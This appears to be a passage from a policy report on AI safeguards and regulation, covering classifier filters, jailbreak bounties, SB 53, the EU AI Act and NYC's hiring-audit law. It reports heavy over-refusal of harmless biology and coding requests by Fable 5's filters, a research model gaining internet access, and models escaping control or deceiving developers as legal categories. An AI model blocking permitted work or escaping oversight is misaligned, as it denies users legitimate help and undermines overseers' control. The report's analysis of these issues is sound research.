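Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe and the classifiers on the same kind of data, so the difference probably arose because the probe used the model's internal state and the classifiers used the text. By the same logic, adding an account review or an identity check to a text filter should help more than adding another text filter. Even keeping a filter separate from the model has some value. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that its classifiers run separately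 from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not switch them off.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are probably the best documented of any developer's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a set of rules defining allowed and harmful content, separate from the document that shapes Claude's character. Anthropic used a language model to generate many examples from these rules and trained two classifiers on them, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

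Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype (red-teaming) in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. According to NeuronFeed, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten such questions, for rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten. However, the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

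Anthropic therefore built an updated version. According to the security company NeuralTrust, artificial attacks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the updated system, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The update raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. The often-quoted 3,000 hours of attacks tested the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic used artificial tests to support its claim that the update was similarly robust.

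In the example of 100 million conversations, an extra 0.38% would mean about 380,000 needless refusals. Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce both needless refusals and the amount of computation. They first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single one that reads each reply together with the question, because some replies look innocent without the question. This was safer but took 50% more computation. Next they put a classifier that needs less computation in front, so that the combined one had to examine only about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they used the linear probe as the first stage. It checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the classifier, and the system decides those cases by a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

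| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and reply together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| The same with a cheaper classifier in front | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

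The reduction in added computing is the firmest of these results. NeuralTrust puts the added computing at about 1%, down from nearly 24%, which removes developers' best excuse for leaving out such a filter. The new design accounts for little of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own implementation of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

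Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. One is too few to estimate a precise rate. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between three and four serious weaknesses, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Tests on recorded attacks give some further support for the final system, since the probe alone let through only about 1.4%, although those attackers had not been working against the probe. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated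 tools and a lot of effort.

### Stricter filters for stronger models

The 0.05% refusal rate came from a filter for a narrow subject, which the researchers ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a much more capable model, with much broader filters. The company said only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier rate because a session can contain many requests, but Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's filters would block many more harmless requests than before.

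A classifier scores each request, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system acts. Lowering that threshold catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and it deliberately made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a method that gets a user slightly past the threshold may unlock only harmless requests.

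In biology, the margin at first covered almost everything, including questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this by arguing that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That argument is fair if the company then improves the filter. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with help from experts and retrained it, which in testing cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. False alarms in this field were especially harmful because Anthropic considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good.

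Pressure after an incident tends to make safeguards block more harmless requests. The government's order in June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The company's tests showed that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the result is right, programmers put up with more interruptions so that Fable 5 would withhold help that was available from other models. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but still more frequent blocking than with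 the less capable Opus 5.

### What outsiders found when they tested the safeguards

Developers' own figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own attacks and definition of success, whereas government testers work across companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute drew on two years of such tests. According to the UK government's summary, it found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get past those of every system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He also reported that attacks seeking help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while those seeking other harmful content took 10 minutes.

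Davies found that a model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. So companies can't count on safeguards improving by themselves as models get smarter. Davies attributes the improvements in safeguards to investment in engineering.

The most recent government assessment of a particular system concerns Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the June order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but the result is not quantified, and it was relayed by the company whose product was restricted.

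In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a more informative comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers ran the same automated attacks against four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

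| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and makes little effort. For some models, expertise led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak may also exist where the result was "none found". AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

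The gap between the models is more reliable than any one price. An attacker who can't get past Fable 5's safeguards can try Grok 4.5 the same afternoon, so the best filter on the market protects the public only to the extent that models with weaker safeguards are less capable or less convenient. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a known defence that some other developer already uses. If so, the companies with weaker safeguards could close much of the gap without new research.

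### Models that anyone can download

Nearly every measure described so far depends on the developer running the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the account, the classifiers or the review, so the developer can't filter their requests or ban them. Users can also train away the model's refusals. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

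This matters more because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a broad index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap narrows whenever a strong open model comes out and then widens again. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

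A general index may not track dangerous abilities closely. In joint tests by the British and American government institutes, the earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, the AI Security Institute reported. Companies also have private models that neither index covers. Still, the figures suggest that when a filter keeps a new ability from the public, a downloadable model with that ability often appears within months rather than years.

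A jailbreak of a closed model matters less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's proposed severity scale starts from how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. As open models catch up, more of what the filters on closed models block will be available elsewhere, and the false alarms that come with blocking it will be harder to justify.

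Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one defence that survives the download, though Moonshot had limited results with it. A model's size can be another. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Kimi K3 is so large that demand for it overwhelmed Moonshot's own computing capacity within three days. Few people can run such a model at home, so most will use it through a hosting company, which can install filters and close accounts. This should stop casual misuse, but it won't stop a well-funded group that rents its own computers, and smaller models with the same abilities will probably follow.

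The surest way to keep dangerous weights from spreading is not to publish them, but that would also deprive many harmless users of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Nobody can switch that model off from abroad, whereas every Fable 5 user lost access on 12 June. Mozilla also notes that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

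The remaining option is to use the months of delay to make attacks less effective. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers at launch so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. A fix protects users only after they install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to others before then. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. No filter at Anthropic or OpenAI could have prevented that, but delivering the updates sooner would have left less time for an attack.

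## How a legal rule reaches an AI developer

FAR.AI found that developers with weak safeguards could copy defences their rivals already use, but nothing obliges them to do so. A law can create that obligation, but people have to carry it out. Legislators decide which companies the rule covers and what those companies must do. Officials have to detect violations, and a court or agency has to penalise them. The company's staff then have to change the product. A failure at any of these steps can leave the model unchanged.

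### Disclosure: California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law on frontier models. It requires developers to publish how they handle the worst risks, but mostly lets them choose how to do so.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both thresholds measure size, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Critics of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, argued that a fixed computing threshold could eventually cover routine models but miss smaller, more efficiently trained ones with worrying capabilities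 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 has the same weakness. According to its preamble, smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm herself falls far below this threshold. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments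 with each new model, but the law does not stop it from releasing a model that did badly in them.

The developer therefore writes much of the standard it has to meet. If it fears a fine for breaking its framework, it can write a vaguer one. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders can at least see that it has weakened the framework. The law's wording also affects how vague a framework can be. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

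California learns of most breaches from the company itself. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. SB 53 sets up no inspections or audits, though it protects some employees who report violations. A company that monitors its models badly will discover and report fewer incidents.

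The definition of an incident is narrow as well. Late amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only once it has led to death or injury. When a model escapes control and hurts nobody, the law requires a report only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. This limit mattered when an OpenAI research model gained internet access in September 2026.

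Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The late amendments cut that ceiling from $10 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties to publish and report but faces no fine under it for ignoring them.

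If all of this works, the public gets an accurate document. The model itself improves only if staff notice a problem while writing the document, or if customers, journalists and researchers read it and press the company to fix something. The law's effect on the model is therefore indirect and depends heavily on people outside the government.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, describes the Illinois law as largely modelled on the other two.

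| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
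| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The shorter deadlines are an improvement, since a dangerous model can do a lot of harm in 15 days. New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and charges large developers for the office's running costs. A dedicated staff is more likely to notice a missing report than an emergency agency that also deals with wildfires.

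The biggest addition is the Illinois audit, which addresses the state's dependence on what companies choose to tell it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass. The company also redacts the report before the state receives it.

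Three states can set something close to a national rule if their laws are similar enough. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever their users are. OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A drawback of this similarity is that a model that falls below the computing threshold in one state falls below it in all three.

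### Duties before sale: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions that some products must meet before anyone can sell them. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people for loans or marks exams. A company selling applicant-ranking software will have to assess its risks, examine the training data for errors and bias, keep logs, and design the product so that a person can oversee and overrule it. It then declares that the product meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers the product in an EU database.

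The EU regime regulates the product more directly than SB 53 does. The legislature, not the developer, writes the requirements, and national authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Checking is weaker because, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center points out, the regime relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. A company could therefore wrongly declare a biased product compliant and put it on the market, and authorities might learn of the bias only when rejected applicants complained.

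The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. An engineer can't do much to meet a duty to make hiring software "accurate" until somebody specifies a test and a passing score.

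Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Its developer must then also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

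### Prohibition: the ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. The Digital Omnibus added this ban, which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too.

A ban suits a product with almost no legitimate use. Nobody has to write a framework or weigh benefits against risks, and the size of the company doesn't matter. Such a product is also easier to detect than a hidden flaw in a frontier model, since an app has to advertise what it does to find customers. The EU AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for violating its prohibitions.

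The ban is hard to apply to general image generators. A model that can edit clothing for a fashion catalogue can probably also remove it, so regulators have to consider how well the developer's guardrails prevent this use. An anonymous operator outside the EU may ignore a fine, and someone running an open-weight model at home doesn't need an app. The ban should still make these tools harder for a fourteen-year-old to find, which would prevent much harm even if determined users got around it.

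### Liability after harm

A person who suffers harm can sue under law that long predates AI. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused the harm. American judges sometimes expect a company to take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a $2 million filter would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster, the expected harm is $5 million, so a company that left the filter out would be careless by this test.

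Product liability concerns the product more than the conduct of the company that made it. In many US states, a claimant can show that a design was defective by pointing to a reasonable, safer alternative. The claim would be much stronger if a rival already used a safeguard that the product lacked. US courts have had to decide whether software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

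Liability applies regardless of how much computing power a developer uses, and legislators don't have to foresee the danger. It can also lead a company to change a product before anyone sues, because its lawyers and insurers will ask what a jury would think. But a victim has to prove what caused the harm. That may be manageable for a family that has the chat logs, but nearly impossible when a terrorist combined a model's answers with a textbook. Cases also take years, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so someone thinking only of money has little reason to prevent losses beyond what the company owns.

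None of the three state frontier laws lets a victim sue for breach of its safety duties. New York and Illinois expressly rule this out, but both preserve people's rights under other law, so victims can still sue for ordinary negligence. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed to limit such claims by making a developer that had published a safety protocol and met other conditions liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. That looks like a bad trade for the public, because publishing a protocol costs a large developer little, while the prospect of paying for careless mistakes is one of its stronger financial reasons to avoid them.

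### When breaking the rule pays

Consider a firm that counts only money. It complies when

*p* × *F* + *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation, *F* is the penalty, *L* is the other losses the firm expects from breaking the rule, and *C* is the cost of complying.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for the companies it covers. Anthropic's securities filing reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, though revenue isn't profit. If complying delayed a model by one day, and the delay lost the company even 1% of that day's revenue, complying would cost more than the fine.

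Suppose complying costs $10 million and the state catches one violation in five. The expected fine is $200,000, so the firm complies only if it expects other losses of more than $9.8 million. For the fine alone to make compliance worthwhile, it would have to exceed $50 million. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a model's computing cost was $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million. The EU's 3% would come to $510 million on a single quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

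California's SB 53 doesn't specify whether a missing framework is a single violation or a new one each day. If each day counts, a year's delay could cost a developer up to $365 million. Illinois does set a daily fine for failing to register, but it is only $1,000.

Firms may comply anyway because *L* can be much larger than *F*. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions the loss of goodwill among AI users. A bank's or hospital's contract may let it drop a supplier that breaks the law. If a company ignored its own published framework, that would be useful evidence in a negligence case. A false safety claim may also break consumer law, which the Federal Trade Commission is using in its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. A scandal also gives legislators a reason to pass a stricter law.

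Most of these losses happen only if someone discovers the violation. If discovery would lose a firm $200 million in customers and lawsuits on top of a $1 million fine, a 20% chance of discovery gives an expected loss of $40.2 million. Tripling the fine raises this to only $40.6 million, while doubling the chance of discovery raises it to $80.4 million. By this reasoning, the Illinois audit should deter violations more than the $3 million fine in the same law.

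The cost of complying may also be low. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the bill as turning those commitments into law. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. A small fine can be enough to hold companies to something they already do. But unless the other losses from a violation are large, SB 53 probably can't make a reluctant company do something expensive, such as delay a profitable model.

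### Too early or too late

Legislators who act early have to guess what the danger will be. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators had to add those rules later, and the ban on nudification apps took until 2026.

The longer legislators wait, the better they understand a technology's effects and the harder it becomes to change, a problem often called the Collingridge dilemma. By December 2027, many employers will have spent years building their recruitment around software that the high-risk rules don't yet govern. Replacing it will cost them money, and its makers will have customers to support them when they ask for another delay.

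AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument, because a duty to publish risk assessments can stay useful when the risks change, whereas a list of forbidden outputs may not. But disclosure only warns the government, and someone must still be able to act on the warning. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would then have to pass them. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in the six months after June 2026.

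Governments can move faster by executive order, as the US government did with Fable 5, but that order ended up cutting off every user. LawAI argued that the episode showed the need for a federal law that deals with such risks in a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way.

### Congress and the states

No such law exists yet. The main dispute is over pre-emption, or how far a federal law should override state laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House, in its framework for Congress, called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, though it would let them keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Supporters of pre-emption reasonably worry about fifty conflicting sets of rules, but the three frontier laws are so alike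 that they are weak evidence of such a conflict.

Congress has so far declined to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have done so. President Trump then tried to do it with an executive order in December 2025. A month later the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a group to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order can't cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department has to refer a law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to grant an injunction.

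The first target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, the only state law that Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. WSGR Data Advisor noted in the summer that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's frontier law, and that the Illinois law seemed more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audits.

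Two drafts in Congress would have replaced the state laws with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would pre-empt state laws on developing models for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), who is one of the draft's two sponsors, lists a California law on training-data summaries among the laws it would pre-empt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the wording could also pre-empt all three frontier laws. In return, the draft would require independent assessment. LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

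A Senate draft from September went further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. On paper this is a better bargain than the House draft, because none of the three state laws lets officials stop a release because the model is too dangerous. Whether it would be better in practice depends on who holds the power and whether they use it. If Congress overrode the state laws and the federal agency then did nothing, the public would lose the disclosure those laws require without any unsafe model being blocked.

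Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. From 1 January 2027, large developers operating in all three states will have to report serious incidents to each state, unless a court or Congress intervenes first.

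## Whether AI laws are obeyed and what they change

The frontier laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The best evidence on whether companies obey AI laws comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which has covered hiring software since July 2023. The law is narrow, but like SB 53 it relies on companies to publish documents and on outsiders to read them.

### An audit law that few employers visibly followed

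Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the software every year for race and sex bias. They must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants that software will assess them. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The study *Null Compliance* (2024) measured how much of this a job seeker could see. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses.

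The data don't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit broke the law. Some might not use hiring software, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students missed. A missing notice might have gone to applicants by email. An employer might also use the software but have decided that the law didn't cover it. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same program when only one of them needs an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight each gives the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

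The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that violate the law. The fault is in the law's design, since its scope depends on a fact that only the employer knows and doesn't have to declare. The city could require every large employer to state whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, why. A false statement would then be a provable violation. SB 53 has less of this problem, since few companies train models on that scale and most of them are well known.

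Local Law 144 also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a program advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 complies with the law but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If it posts nothing, it risks a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year in penalties, which may be much less than a discrimination case would cost.

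Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the Cornell researchers collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

Even an honest audit can miss bias, because the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and employers, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software advances 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. In each job, the less-selected group advances at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5, which is far below the warning level. In the merged data, 90 of 200 men and 90 of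 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Most applicants would never call, because they wouldn't know that software had rejected them.

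The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had taken the companies' names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which listed employers that had posted audits. It therefore checked companies that had at least tried to comply and did not check those that had posted nothing.

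*Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that the law does allow such investigations but that the department rarely conducts them. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, since an agency that rarely investigates will find little evidence whether or not violations are widespread. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full, but Timko and Schmidt note that it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding violations without a complaint.

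### What California can check

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence as well as compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing the law, describes this as a response to the dilemma of legislating too early or too late. Companies' disclosures should inform later laws, and government bodies are supposed to verify their claims.

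Developers have published at least some of what the law requires. Anthropic, for example, released a framework written for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. But the largest developers already published such documents voluntarily, so a framework's existence is poor evidence that the law changed anything. A better test would be to compare frameworks from before and after January 2026 to see whether the later ones add burdensome commitments.

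SB 53 is weaker on verification. The state can easily check that a company has posted a framework on its website and published a risk summary with each new model, but it can't tell from these documents whether the company ran its tests properly or left out an embarrassing result. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

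From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, which should provide some numbers. Very few incidents in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because careful companies and secretive ones both file few reports.

Singer and colleagues recommend that California increase its supply of outside evaluators, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also identify choices the state has to make early, including how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports officials should read first. New York's experience suggests that such administrative details matter, since a misrouted phone call contributed as much to the failure of Local Law 144 as anything in its text.

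The state will also have trouble finding staff. Since working on the Carnegie study, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Three moves are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the state is hiring from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees, which can usually pay more.

California passed two more laws on AI auditors in 2026. One creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers, and the other a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to have an audit, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. In November, Newsom announced recommendations that go further, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state set baseline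 safety standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and let it order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Most of this would probably need new legislation, and Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January. OpenAI has also called for stronger rules, asking in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

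### Europe's first demands

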